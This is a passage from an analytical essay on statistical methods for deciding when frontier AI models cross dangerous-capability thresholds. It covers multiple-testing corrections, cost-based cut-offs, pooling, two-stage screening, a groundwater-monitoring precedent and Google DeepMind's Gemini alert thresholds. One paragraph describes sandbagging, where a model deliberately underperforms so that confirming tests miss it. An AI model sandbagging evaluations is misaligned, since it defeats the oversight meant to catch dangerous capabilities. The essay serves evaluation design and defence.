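That comparison is least informative when the old test has become too easy. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score near the top. A saturated test can't clear a model, so dropping it removes an obstacle to clearance. If the developer has no harder test ready, it can no longer rule out a crossing, and under a clearing rule it has to treat the threshold as crossed until it has a harder test.

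## Deciding whether correction suits a precautionary decision

All the procedures so far put a limit on errors, usually 5%, and spread it over several checks or releases. Some statisticians think researchers should not do this at all. Their arguments are mostly about medical studies, where a false finding and a missed one may do comparable harm. Missing a model that has crossed a capability threshold could be much worse than a false alarm, so their arguments may not apply here.

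### The case against correcting

*Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) traces the clearest argument against correction back to Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, Rothman (1990) points out that a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, whether the researcher runs one test or a billion. More tests produce more mistakes only because they produce more conclusions. Rothman compares correction to an insurance policy that protects against false findings but raises the chance of missing real ones.

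He also objects to what he calls the universal null hypothesis, the idea that chance is the first explanation for anything researchers observe. He argues that science assumes nature follows regular laws, so researchers should follow up leads even if some turn out to be wrong.

Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, adds that a correction makes the meaning of one result depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. For example, if a developer goes from checking eight thresholds to 16 and keeps a 5% family-wise limit, the Bonferroni correction raises the chance of missing a clear crossing in biology from 50% to 59%, even though the biology test has not changed. Perneger recommends that researchers instead describe which tests they ran and why.

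Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, answers both of them. The Bonferroni correction does not require the universal null hypothesis to be true, because it limits the chance of a wrong rejection even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. Frane concedes that the choice of family is partly subjective, but argues that the choice of sample size is too, and that researchers can make both in a principled way. He thinks the remedy for missed effects is a larger sample, and that researchers who can't get one should hold back their claims until someone runs a bigger study.

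Frane is right about the mathematics, and the universal null hypothesis is plausible for capability thresholds, since a small model may be below all eight. But his advice about holding back does not work on release day, because a scientist with an unclear result can refrain from making a claim, while a developer has to release the model with the safeguards, release it without them, or delay.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue against strict correction specifically for dangerous AI capabilities. They want developers to measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They divide people's performance with the model by people's performance without it, so a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with the model.

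They argue that studies of this kind should invert the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. They recommend:

- planning for at least 95% power at a 5% error rate, for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern (a ratio of 5, for instance)
- using lenient corrections for multiple tests, because strict ones such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks"
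- reporting raw and corrected p-values together, with effect sizes and confidence intervals
- claiming safety only after an equivalence test, which has to show that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

A Bonferroni correction makes a test more likely to miss a real effect unless the sample grows. A one-sided 5% test with 95% power misses the effect it was designed to detect 5% of the time. If researchers correct for eight studies without adding participants, it misses the effect 21% of the time. They would need about 59% more participants to restore 95% power.

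*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives nearly the opposite advice for the same kind of trial, recommending a 0.5% error rate for novel claims. Yet it also warns that underestimating AI capabilities can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety.

The advice from Vaccaro and colleagues has two gaps. They don't say how lenient a correction should be, so a developer that publishes a raw p-value of 0.03 and a corrected one of 0.24 still has to decide which to act on. They also recommend equivalence tests, a kind of clearing test, where a lenient correction makes it easier to declare a dangerous model safe.

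### The case for correcting

Safeguards also have drawbacks. Needless biological safeguards may make a model refuse to help vaccine researchers and students, and needless cyber safeguards hinder people who defend computer systems. A false alarm can also delay a release for weeks. In the worst case of the running example, uncorrected alarm tests cause at least one false alarm at about a third of releases.

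False alarms may do damage beyond the particular model. If most declared crossings turn out to be mistakes, staff and the public will probably take the next one less seriously. A developer tired of false alarms might also raise its thresholds until the alarms stop, which would make real crossings harder to catch.

Another argument is based on incentives. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, the economists who criticised the FDA's all-endpoints rule, examine it in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2026). They start by agreeing with Rothman's side that although someone who makes more decisions is more likely to make at least one mistake, this doesn't show that each decision needs a stricter rule.

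In their model, a company pays for a trial and a regulator approves every treatment that passes its test. The regulator's worst case is that all the treatments are harmful. It then wants the company not to run the trial at all, so the company's expected gain from lucky results has to be no greater than the cost of the trial. Let J be the number of tests, α the error rate of each, b the company's gain from one approval and C the cost of the trial. The expected gain from luck is J × α × b, and the regulator sets

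α = C/(J × b)

If the trial costs the same however many treatments it includes, α is proportional to 1/J, which is the Bonferroni correction. If the cost is proportional to the number of treatments, α doesn't change. Real drug trials are in between. Using published data in which 46% of the cost is fixed, Viviano and colleagues calculate that a regulator who accepts an error rate of 5% for one test should accept 3.2% for each of two and 1.9% for each of eight, compared with 0.6% for each of eight under Bonferroni.

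For capability thresholds, this supports correcting clearing tests, because a rejection that occurs by chance lets the developer omit a safeguard, while a chance alarm gains the developer nothing. The size of the correction depends on how testing costs grow. Extra automated questions cost little once a team has built its testing software, so a correction close to Bonferroni would be appropriate. Separate laboratory trials for each threshold would need much less correction. The model assumes that an outside regulator sets the error rate and that the company specifies its tests beforehand, and neither is generally true of developers' own frameworks.

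A third position is to use clearing tests, for which a correction reduces missed crossings, so evaluators don't have to choose between correction and precaution. This position assumes that whoever wants to leave off the safeguards should supply the evidence. Opponents can reply that it puts needless safeguards on many harmless models. It also provides no reason to set the limit on missed crossings at 5% rather than 1% or 10%.

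### How other fields weigh missed harms

Drug regulators apply different standards to claims of benefit and signs of harm. A company claiming a benefit usually has to control its family-wise error rate. TGA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), European guidance published by Australia's regulator, does not require this control when a company names its primary measures beforehand and treats all others as supporting evidence.

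But companies must also show that their drugs are safe, according to the opening lines of *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, the international guideline on trial statistics. Trials record many possible side effects, and a researcher who corrected for all of them could easily overlook a real one. In *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, the slides for a 2017 talk, Benda calls a correction "counterproductive" when tests are meant to flag potential risks. He adds that the regulator aims to show that harm is absent, and that failing to prove harm does not show this.

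Drug safety monitoring closely resembles checking capability thresholds, but a flagged side effect usually leads to more analysis, whereas declaring that a model has crossed a threshold may trigger safeguards immediately. Drug safety is therefore a better precedent for sensitive early warnings than for final decisions made without correcting for multiple comparisons.

In *Non-adjustment for multiple testing in multi-arm trials of distinct treatments*, Parker and Weir (2020) similarly argue that researchers who compare several unrelated treatments in one trial should by default not correct for the number of treatments, because nobody would ask for a correction if each treatment had its own trial. Capability thresholds with separate safeguards are similar.

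In environmental science, *Statistical Power Analysis and the Precautionary Principle* (1992), by Randall Peterman and Michael M'Gonigle, argues for weighing missed harms. Pollution studies traditionally presume that there is no harm, so a small study of noisy data will often find none. They wanted regulators to ask how likely a study was to detect a harmful effect if there was one. If that probability, called the study's power, was low, a negative result was no reason to delay action.

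A developer could keep running alarm tests but count a test that found no crossing only if it had, say, 95% power against a clearly crossed model. This rule is safer than trusting every negative result, but it ignores the score. Suppose a model solves 38 of 100 tasks and the threshold is 50%. The test had only about 35% power against a model with a true score of 56.25%, so the developer would add safeguards under this rule. Yet the 95% upper bound on the model's true score is about 46%, so a clearing test would have cleared it.

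### Putting a price on each mistake

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that how sure a scientist needs to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. She argued that scientists make such judgments even when they classify an ambiguous tissue sample, before they test a hypothesis. An evaluator makes a similar judgment when deciding whether to count a model's refusal as a correct answer.

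Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. This division of work is useful for capability testing, because evaluators know the tests and a board or regulator is better placed to judge the consequences. It doesn't remove the value judgments that Douglas describes, since evaluators make some of them when they estimate the probability.

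Suppose the people responsible decide that a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the model has probability p of having crossed the threshold, given the test result, then leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of 50p and switching them on has an expected loss of 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/51, so the developer should switch the safeguards on whenever the probability of a crossing is above about 2%.

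To turn this into a cut-off for the score, the developer also needs the prior probability, before the test, that the model has crossed the threshold. We use 10% here. For simplicity, we assume that scores, measured in standard errors, are normally distributed around 0 for models that have not crossed the threshold and around 2.5 for models that have.

1. The prior odds of a crossing are 0.1/0.9, or 1/9.
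2. A score of z is exp(−(z − 2.5)²/2)/exp(−z²/2) times as likely from a crossed model as from an uncrossed one. This simplifies to exp(2.5z − 3.125).
3. The odds after the test are the prior odds times this ratio. The developer acts when they are above 1/50, so exp(2.5z − 3.125) has to be greater than 9/50.
4. Taking logarithms gives 2.5z > 3.125 + ln 0.18, or 2.5z > 1.41. The cut-off is therefore 0.56.

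With a cut-off of 0.56, about 29% of models that have not crossed the threshold would be flagged (the false alarm rate), and about 3% of models that have crossed it would be missed (the miss rate). If the two mistakes were equally bad, the ratio in the third step would have to be greater than 9, which would raise the cut-off to 2.13. The false alarm rate would then be 1.7% and the miss rate 36%.

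The next table applies several rules to eight thresholds of this kind, of which a model has crossed 0.8 on average. A clearing test limits the chance of missing a model that has crossed a threshold. Losses are in units of one false alarm, and the last column gives the loss from a missed crossing at which each rule would have been the best choice.

| Rule | Cut-off | False alarms per release | Missed crossings per release | Average cost per release | Best if a miss costs |
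|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm test, 5%, corrected for eight | 2.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 20.0 | 0.4 |
| Alarm test, 5% | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Clearing test, 5% | 0.86 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 3.4 | 24 |
| Cost-based cut-off | 0.56 | 2.1 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 50 |
| Clearing test, 5%, corrected for eight | 0.00 | 3.6 | 0.005 | 3.8 | about 200 |

In this example, a corrected alarm test makes sense only if a false alarm is two and a half times as bad as a missed crossing, and hardly anyone believes it is. Correcting the alarm test raises the average loss from 8.2 to 20.0. Correcting the clearing test makes little difference, because the average loss is only slightly higher than the best rule's with or without the correction.

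Choosing a conventional error rate implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Viviano and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist Aleksey Tetenov, who used minimax regret, a criterion that needs no prior probability. He found that a decision-maker who tests at 5% is acting as if a wrong rejection were 102 times as regrettable as a wrong failure to reject. At 1%, the figure is 970. A developer who runs alarm tests at 5% is therefore acting as if a false alarm were 102 times as regrettable as a missed crossing.

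Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that the Bonferroni correction is justified only if real effects are very unlikely beforehand and false positives do far more harm than false negatives to everyone with a stake in the decision. They still think that making no correction at all would be very misleading in a large search through weak possibilities.

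The prior probability matters as much as the costs, as this table shows for a missed crossing that is 50 times as bad as a false alarm:

| Prior probability of a crossing | Cut-off | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.45 | 0.7% | 48% |
| 1% | 1.52 | 6% | 16% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 29% | 3% |
| 50% | −0.31 | 62% | 0.2% |

If only one model in a thousand has crossed the threshold, the best cut-off is almost the same as Bonferroni's for eight tests. The match is a coincidence, but strict tests do work well when real effects are rare, as in genetics, where researchers search through huge numbers of candidates and expect very few to matter. A new flagship model that is close to several thresholds is more likely to have crossed one, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

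Both inputs are open to dispute. In *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, Greenland (2021) shows that the right adjustment is extremely sensitive to how bad each kind of error is taken to be. He considers strong disagreement among stakeholders inevitable, and argues that nobody can justify a decision without stating how bad they take each error to be. In the example with a 10% prior, someone who thinks a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm would accept a false-alarm rate of 11% and a miss rate of 10%. Someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad would accept a false-alarm rate of 74% to get the miss rate below 0.1%.

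The method won't settle an argument between a company that loses sales and a public that carries the risk of a catastrophe, but it does focus them on the right question, which is how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. That ratio has to be set before the test. Otherwise, a developer can see a score of 0.8 and then choose a ratio, such as 20 to 1, that lets it leave the safeguards off.

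A developer can reduce the burden of false alarms by using more than one level of response. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, proposes testing the same hypothesis at several error rates, each tied to its own decision. In Aisbett's example, researchers studying dogs' diets would enlist local vets if a result was significant at 5% and veterinary organisations for a wider campaign if it was significant at 1%.

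Suppose close monitoring causes a loss of 0.5 when it isn't needed and prevents half of the harm from a missed crossing, or 25. Restrictions on use add a loss of 5 when they aren't needed and prevent the other 25. The developer should then start monitoring when the probability of a crossing is above about 2%, and add restrictions when it is above about 17%. A model that hasn't crossed the threshold would still get monitoring 29% of the time but restrictions only 7% of the time.

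### Why the number of thresholds can drop out

The calculation for the cut-off never used the number of thresholds. To see when this is justified, write the total expected cost as a sum over the thresholds. For each threshold, it includes

(1 − π) × F × (false alarm rate) + π × M × (miss rate)

where π is the prior probability of a crossing, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crossing. A developer that moves the cut-off for biology changes the biology term and nothing else. The lowest total therefore comes from choosing the best cut-off for each threshold separately, and adding a ninth threshold changes none of the other eight.

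This requires the losses to add up, so that two missed crossings are twice as bad as one. It also requires that the checks' random errors be unrelated and that a crossing in one area not make a crossing in another more likely.

A family-wise error rate fits a different kind of loss, in which the first mistake does all the damage and later ones add none. *Why are two mistakes not worse than one* (2016) criticises this assumption in clinical trials and proposes controlling the expected number of false claims instead. That suits missed crossings better, since a model that lacks both its biological and its cyber safeguards is surely worse than one that lacks only the first. Frane notes that the Bonferroni correction already controls the expected number of wrong rejections as well as the chance of at least one. With that correction, a developer that runs eight clearing tests at 0.625% each can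 expect at most 0.05 missed crossings per release, a limit that Holm's procedure doesn't guarantee.

### When the number matters again

#### Limited staff

An alarm only helps if someone can act on it. With the cost-based cut-off, the developer in the example gets 2.8 alarms per release on average, of which 2.1 are false. If its staff can handle only two, it has to raise the cut-off, and the more thresholds it checks, the higher the cut-off has to be:

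| Thresholds | Cut-off that gives two alarms per release | Misses | Probability of a crossing at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.94 | 6% | 5% |
| 16 | 1.65 | 20% | 23% |
| 32 | 2.38 | 45% | 65% |

This has the same effect as a correction for multiple comparisons, and here it makes the best use of the available staff. But with 32 thresholds, the developer would take no action on a threshold that the model had probably crossed. The table is a reason to hire more people, or to switch on safeguards without waiting for staff to investigate.

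#### Alarm fatigue

About 73% of alarms are false with the cost-based cut-off, compared with 36% for an uncorrected test and 10% for a corrected one. People who hear many false alarms tend to stop responding, as hospitals have found with bedside monitors. If staff begin to dismiss alarms without checking them properly, they will dismiss some real ones.

In the example, the uncorrected alarm test has a lower expected loss than the cost-based test if staff dismiss more than about 14% of all alarms under the cost-based test and none under the stricter uncorrected test. A developer could measure the dismissal rate by occasionally sending its reviewers a result from a model known to be dangerous and recording how often they act on it.

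Whether alarm fatigue justifies a correction depends on its cause. If staff tire because too large a share of alarms are false, the number of thresholds doesn't matter, because 73% of alarms are false with either eight thresholds or 80 of the same kind. The developer should then use a somewhat higher cut-off for all of them. If staff tire because of the number of false alarms, which is about 12 a year with eight thresholds, each added threshold makes the problem worse, so the cut-off should rise with the number of thresholds.

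#### Shared safeguards

Some safeguards protect against several dangers. Security against theft of the model, for instance, reduces the risk in every area. Once the developer has paid for that security, a second false alarm that requires the same safeguard adds no expense.

Suppose one package of safeguards covers all eight thresholds, and after testing, the model has a 1% chance of having crossed each one. Every probability is below the 2% limit, so separate decisions would leave all the safeguards off. But if the crossings are independent, the chance that the model has crossed at least one is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%, and the developer should switch the package on. If the probabilities are equal, the developer should switch it on once each exceeds about 0.25%. Adding thresholds here means acting on weaker evidence for each, whereas correcting an alarm test means requiring stronger evidence for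 each.

The opposite can happen with false alarms. If any alarm delays the entire release by a month, further false alarms add no delay. This fits the family-wise error rate, which treats one false alarm the same as several. A developer in this position could correct its alarm tests, but it would do better not to delay the whole release over one uncertain score.

### Pooling the thresholds

The remaining condition was that a crossing in one area gives no information about the others, which is unlikely to be true. A model that has become much better at biology has probably improved at hacking as well. In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012), Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima proposed using such connections by fitting a hierarchical model instead of correcting p-values. The hierarchical model treats the true values behind several results as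 draws from a common distribution and estimates them together.

Measure each score in standard errors from its threshold. Suppose the model's true positions on the eight thresholds vary around an average μ with variance τ². The hierarchical estimate for a threshold with score x is

μ + B × (x − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + 1)

Each score moves toward the average. If the true positions vary a lot, B is close to 1 and the scores barely move. If the scores differ by no more than chance would explain, B is close to 0 and they all move to the average.

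This makes false alarms less likely without any adjustment for the number of tests. With B at one half, a score 2.5 standard errors above the average becomes an estimate 1.25 of those standard errors above it, with a new standard error 0.71 times the original. The evidence that this threshold differs from the average therefore falls from 2.5 standard errors to about 1.8. Scores that are high by chance cause the false alarms, and they tend to move the most.

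Greenland and Hofman prefer hierarchical methods to conventional corrections because hierarchical methods use information about how the effects are related. They also stress that these methods don't resolve how to weigh the consequences of errors. A hierarchical model gives a better estimate of the probability that a threshold has been crossed, but the developer still has to decide whether a probability of 2% or 20% is enough to act on.

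The method can go seriously wrong for dangerous capabilities. Suppose seven of the scores are −3.4, −2.8, −2.4, −2.0, −1.7, −1.1 and −0.6, so the model looks safely below most of its thresholds. The eighth score, in biology, is higher because the training data included many laboratory protocols. The table gives the probability that the model has crossed the biology threshold, first from the biology score alone (with no prior information) and then from a simple hierarchical model that estimates μ and τ² from the eight scores and treats those estimates as exact.

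| Biology score | Probability from this score alone | Probability after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 84% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 99.4% | 94% |

With a biology score exactly on the threshold, pooling reduces the probability of a crossing from 50% to well below the 2% limit, so the developer leaves the safeguards off. Because the other seven scores are low, the hierarchical model treats the biology score as mostly luck. A full Bayesian analysis would allow for uncertainty about μ and τ² and give a higher probability, but it would still pull the biology estimate toward the average, even though the testing programme needs to find outliers of this kind.

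Pooling can also make a developer more careful. If the other seven scores were equally far above their thresholds and the biology score was −1, pooling would raise the probability that the model had crossed the biology threshold from 16% to 70%. Pooling helps when a model has improved in general, but it does harm when the improvement is confined to one domain.

The calculation assumes that the evaluators had no reason, before the test, to expect one threshold to differ from the rest. Greenland and Hofman give the example of an epidemiologist studying many occupational exposures, who should not pool their effects with those of age and sex because nobody expects the two groups of effects to be similar. Likewise, evaluators who know that a model was trained on laboratory protocols shouldn't pool its biology and manipulation scores, at least not without including the training data in the hierarchical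 model.

Evaluators have other ways to keep pooling from hiding an outlier. They can pool only closely related tests, such as several measures of laboratory knowledge. They can use a distribution with heavier tails than the normal one, which allows for occasional extreme values and pulls them less toward the average. Or they can calculate the probability with and without pooling, and switch on the safeguards if either result is above the limit. This last rule gives up the reduction in false alarms, but keeps the warning that pooling provides when a model has improved on all the tests.

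## Screening first and confirming second

In the last section, treating a missed crossing as 50 times as bad as a false alarm gave a cut-off of 0.56 standard errors. That cut-off misses only 2.6% of crossings, but it also flags 29% of the thresholds that a model has not crossed. Doctors who screen healthy people for cancer have a similar problem, and they follow a positive result with another test before they treat anyone. A developer can likewise run another test on each flagged threshold before acting on it.

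### What a second test changes

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a sensitive screening test on every threshold.
2. Where it raises an alarm, run a confirming test on fresh tasks.
3. Declare a crossing only if the confirming test is also above its cut-off.

As in the cost calculation, scores vary around 0 for a model that has not crossed a threshold and around 2.5 for one that has. Suppose the confirming test is independent of the screening test, has the same precision (400 tasks) and uses a cut-off of 0.5. A model that has not crossed the threshold exceeds the screening cut-off 29% of the time and the confirming cut-off 31% of the time, so it exceeds both about 9% of the time (0.29 × 0.31). A model that has crossed the threshold exceeds both about 95% of the time (0.974 × 0.977), so adding the confirming test raises the miss rate from 2.6% to about 5%.

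If a model has crossed none of the eight thresholds, adding a confirming test lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 93% to 52%. The developer needs about 2.3 confirming tests per release, because the screening test flags that many thresholds on average.

Those 2.3 tests use 920 tasks. The developer could instead spread the same tasks over all eight thresholds and run one larger test of about 515 tasks on each. The table compares these designs and a few others.

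| Design | False alarm, one threshold | Missed crossing | Any false alarm, eight uncrossed thresholds | Tasks per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test only | 29% | 2.6% | 93% | 3,200 |
| Confirming test with cut-off at 0.5 | 9% | 5% | 52% | about 4,120 |
| Confirming test with cut-off at 1.64 | 1.4% | 22% | 11% | about 4,120 |
| Average of both scores, cut-off at 1.2 | 4% | 5% | 28% | about 4,120 |
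| One larger test on every threshold | 12% | 5% | 64% | about 4,120 |
| Two tests on every threshold, averaged | 3% | 5% | 22% | 6,400 |

Screening first and then running a confirming test gives fewer false alarms than one larger test with the same number of tasks and the same miss rate. Developers can reduce false alarms further by averaging the two scores instead of discarding the screening score. Running both tests on every threshold and averaging the scores is slightly more accurate, but it takes over 50% more tasks, and most of the extra tasks are spent on thresholds that the model was not close to.

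The advantage is less clear when misses are very costly. With the last section's 50-to-1 ratio and 10% prior, the average loss per release is 3.1 for the screening test alone and 2.6 with a confirming test at 0.5. One larger test would bring it down to about 2.4 if it had its own cost-based cut-off. Averaging the two scores, with a cut-off at 0.9, gives about 1.9. (None of these figures includes the price of the tests.)

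The screening score matters even when a confirming test follows. Suppose a model scores 3.0 on the screening test and 0.4 on the confirming test. It would be cleared on the confirming score alone, but given both scores, the probability that it has crossed the threshold is 51%.

### How a second test can mislead

The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the false alarm rate is about 15.5% instead of 9%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across the eight thresholds is 74%. If both tests use the same tasks and prompts, the second result may add almost no information.

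Sandbagging is a worse problem, because a second test gives the model another chance to avoid being flagged. If a model has crossed a threshold but underperforms enough to look like one that hasn't, the screening test still flags it 29% of the time, but both tests flag it only 9% of the time. A confirming test should therefore differ from the screening test in more than its tasks. A different team could run it with its own prompts, or test people working with the model instead of the model alone.

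Better confirming tests also tend to be slower. With six releases a year, a team has two months between releases, and a laboratory trial may take longer than that. If each confirming test takes the team a month, it can finish two before the next release, but each release produces an average of 2.3 false alarms to check, so the backlog grows by nearly two tests a year. The load is also uneven, with three or more false alarms at 42% of releases.

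The developer may have released another model by the time the result arrives, and that model needs its own test even if the old one passes.

Passing the confirming test after an alarm does not prove that a model is safe. With the cut-off at 0.5, a model that passes still has about a 1.2% chance of having crossed the flagged threshold, three times the chance for a threshold that never raised an alarm. If the confirming score was only just below the cut-off, the chance is about 5%. If the developer instead confirms with an ordinary 5% alarm test, whose cut-off is 1.64, a pass leaves a 7% chance of a crossing, well above the 2% at which the developer in the example should switch safeguards on.

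### Safeguards between the two tests

In the example, the probability that a threshold has been crossed rises from 10% before the screening test to about 27% after an alarm. If the developer waits for the confirming test before acting, users can meanwhile misuse every capability that has crossed its threshold, including those the screening test correctly flagged. The developer should therefore apply the safeguards at the first alarm and remove them only if the confirming test justifies it.

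The developer doesn't need to apply all the safeguards at once. In the last section's example with two levels of response, monitoring was worthwhile above a 2% probability of a crossing and restrictions on use above 17%. These probabilities correspond to screening scores of 0.56 and about 1.5. A model that scores between the two would get monitoring until the confirming test is finished, and one that scores higher would get restrictions as well. About three-quarters of false alarms fall in the lower range and would lead only to temporary monitoring.

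Some decisions can't be reversed if the confirming test finds a crossing. The main one is publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The developer should delay such steps after any alarm, even a weak one. If the confirming test breaks down or never finishes, the developer should keep the safeguards on by default.

### Groundwater monitoring

The most detailed precedent for this design, EPA's *Unified Guidance* (2009), comes from groundwater monitoring. Operators of US landfills and hazardous waste sites have to check for leaks. They sample wells around the site and compare the concentration of each substance with a limit calculated from clean background samples. According to ASTM (2017), a standards organisation, operators typically test for 10 to 50 or more substances in 5 to 100 or more wells, which can mean hundreds of comparisons in each round of sampling.

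With a 1% false positive rate per test, a site that runs 100 tests has more than a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. EPA recommends designing a site's testing programme so that this chance is 10% a year across all substances, wells and rounds of testing. Using a yearly figure holds large and small sites to the same standard, however often they test. EPA accepts that false alarms will add up over a permit of five or ten years, and the rules allow an operator to show that an alarm was false.

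The 10% has to cover all the tests, so testing more substances makes each test weaker. If an operator tests 40 substances at 20 wells twice a year, each of the 1,600 tests gets an error rate of about 0.006%. With 10 substances, each test gets 0.025%. EPA suggests formally testing perhaps 10 to 15 substances that reliably indicate a leak, while still measuring the others. Substances that have never appeared in the background samples don't count against the 10%. For those, two measurable detections in a row count as evidence of a leak.

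Even so, the error rate per test is usually too small for a single sample to detect much. EPA therefore recommends retesting at almost every site, under one of these plans:

| Plan | The well passes if |
|---|---|
| 1-of-2 | The first sample or one resample is within the limit |
| 1-of-3 | The first sample or either of up to two resamples is within the limit |
| 1-of-4 | The first sample or any of up to three resamples is within the limit |
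| Modified California | The first sample is within the limit, or two of three resamples are |

The operator takes resamples only where the first sample exceeds the limit. Since a false alarm now requires several high samples, the operator can set a much lower limit. EPA works through a site with 500 tests and a 1-of-3 plan. A false alarm at one well requires three high samples in a row, so if each is too high with probability ω, the false alarm rate for that test is ω³. To keep the whole site at 10%, ω has to satisfy

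1 − (1 − ω³)^500 = 10%

which gives ω = 5.95%. Without resampling, each sample could exceed the limit only 0.02% of the time.

This greatly improves detection. If the operator knew the background exactly, the limit would fall from about 3.5 standard deviations above the background average to about 1.6. A single sample would detect a rise of three standard deviations 30% of the time, while the 1-of-3 plan would detect it 79% of the time. A clean site would need about 532 samples instead of 500. Averaging three samples from every well would detect the rise 95% of the time, but would take 1,500 samples. EPA likewise finds that retesting is at best as powerful as one test on the average of the same number of samples. Retesting has the advantage of usually needing fewer samples, because most clean wells pass on the first.

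In practice, operators estimate the background from a limited number of samples. If those samples are low by chance, the limit is too low for the first sample and every resample, so false alarms tend to occur together. EPA warns that the true false alarm rate can then be substantially higher than the formula predicts, especially with fewer than about 50 background samples, and its published limits allow for this. Capability tests have the same problem when developers base a cut-off on a small group of human experts and use it at both stages.

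Resamples must also be far enough apart in time to be independent. EPA considers three resamples the practical maximum for sites that test twice a year, and operators must choose their plan before collecting the data.

An operator could meet the false alarm target with tests that hardly ever detect anything, so EPA also sets a minimum power. Over a year, each test should have at least a 55–60% chance of detecting a rise of three standard deviations and an 80–85% chance of detecting a rise of four. EPA judges the whole programme by a hard case, in which one substance has leaked into one well and everything else is clean. If a site uses several methods, the least powerful one has to meet the standard.

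The minimum rules out some plans. In one of EPA's examples, a small landfill tests five substances at eight wells twice a year, with six background samples from each well. The 1-of-2 and modified California plans don't have enough power there, but the 1-of-3 plan does.

Developers could adopt most of this structure, including a yearly target for false alarms, a retesting plan fixed in advance, and a minimum power for the weakest test. But their minimum would need to be higher than EPA's. A groundwater test that only just meets EPA's standard misses 40–45% of three-standard-deviation rises over a year, and that miss rate is far too high for tests of dangerous capabilities.

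The 1-of-m plans also let one low result cancel several high ones. That is reasonable if a dirty bottle or a laboratory error can easily produce a high reading. With an AI model, accidental low scores are often more likely than accidental high ones, for example because of refusals or poor prompts. A developer should therefore investigate a low confirming score that follows a high screening score before accepting it.

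### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum describes how developers specify points at which a model needs further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. Google DeepMind separates the points for assessment from those for safeguards. It sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between an alert threshold and its critical level is a safety buffer.

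When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually with added safeguards. If rapid progress makes the buffer between the two levels too small, it may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That can be sensible, but a developer that raises the threshold after every alert ends up with no buffer.

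The buffer has to cover the progress a developer expects before the next assessment, plus an allowance for noise. Suppose the critical level is 50% on the 400-task suite and each new model gains five percentage points. If the current model's true score is 45%, the next model will reach the critical level. To flag the current model 95% of the time, the developer has to set the alert 1.645 standard errors below 45%, at about 40.9%. If it runs a full assessment only at every second release, the alert has to be at about 35.9%. If progress speeds up to ten points per release, an alert at 40.9% will flag a model one release away from the critical level only 36% of the time.

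Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Each challenge covered a single step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google DeepMind then tested the model on 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks, and it solved none of them from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but kept its cyber safeguards on as a precaution.

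Its method was cautious. It had commissioned the harder challenges in advance because it expected the old ones to become too easy. It gave the model 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It also counted two challenges that the model had solved with unintended shortcuts, after experts judged that the model could probably have solved them properly.

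The confirming evidence was still thin. Even if the 13 challenges are a fair sample of realistic attacks, zero out of 13 is compatible with a model that could solve up to 21% of such challenges (the 95% upper bound). Google DeepMind called the results preliminary, and its cyber assessment doesn't give the number of solved challenges that would have changed the conclusion. Because the safeguards stayed on, a mistake here would have been much less serious.

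The alert had already been on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it stayed on for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the latter's model card, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Once every new model sets off an alert, the alert no longer helps to decide which models need a closer look, and only the confirming test can distinguish between them. Mowshowitz reports that later in 2026, Google DeepMind could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical cyber level, and that it added new safeguards. The alert had therefore given well over a year's warning.

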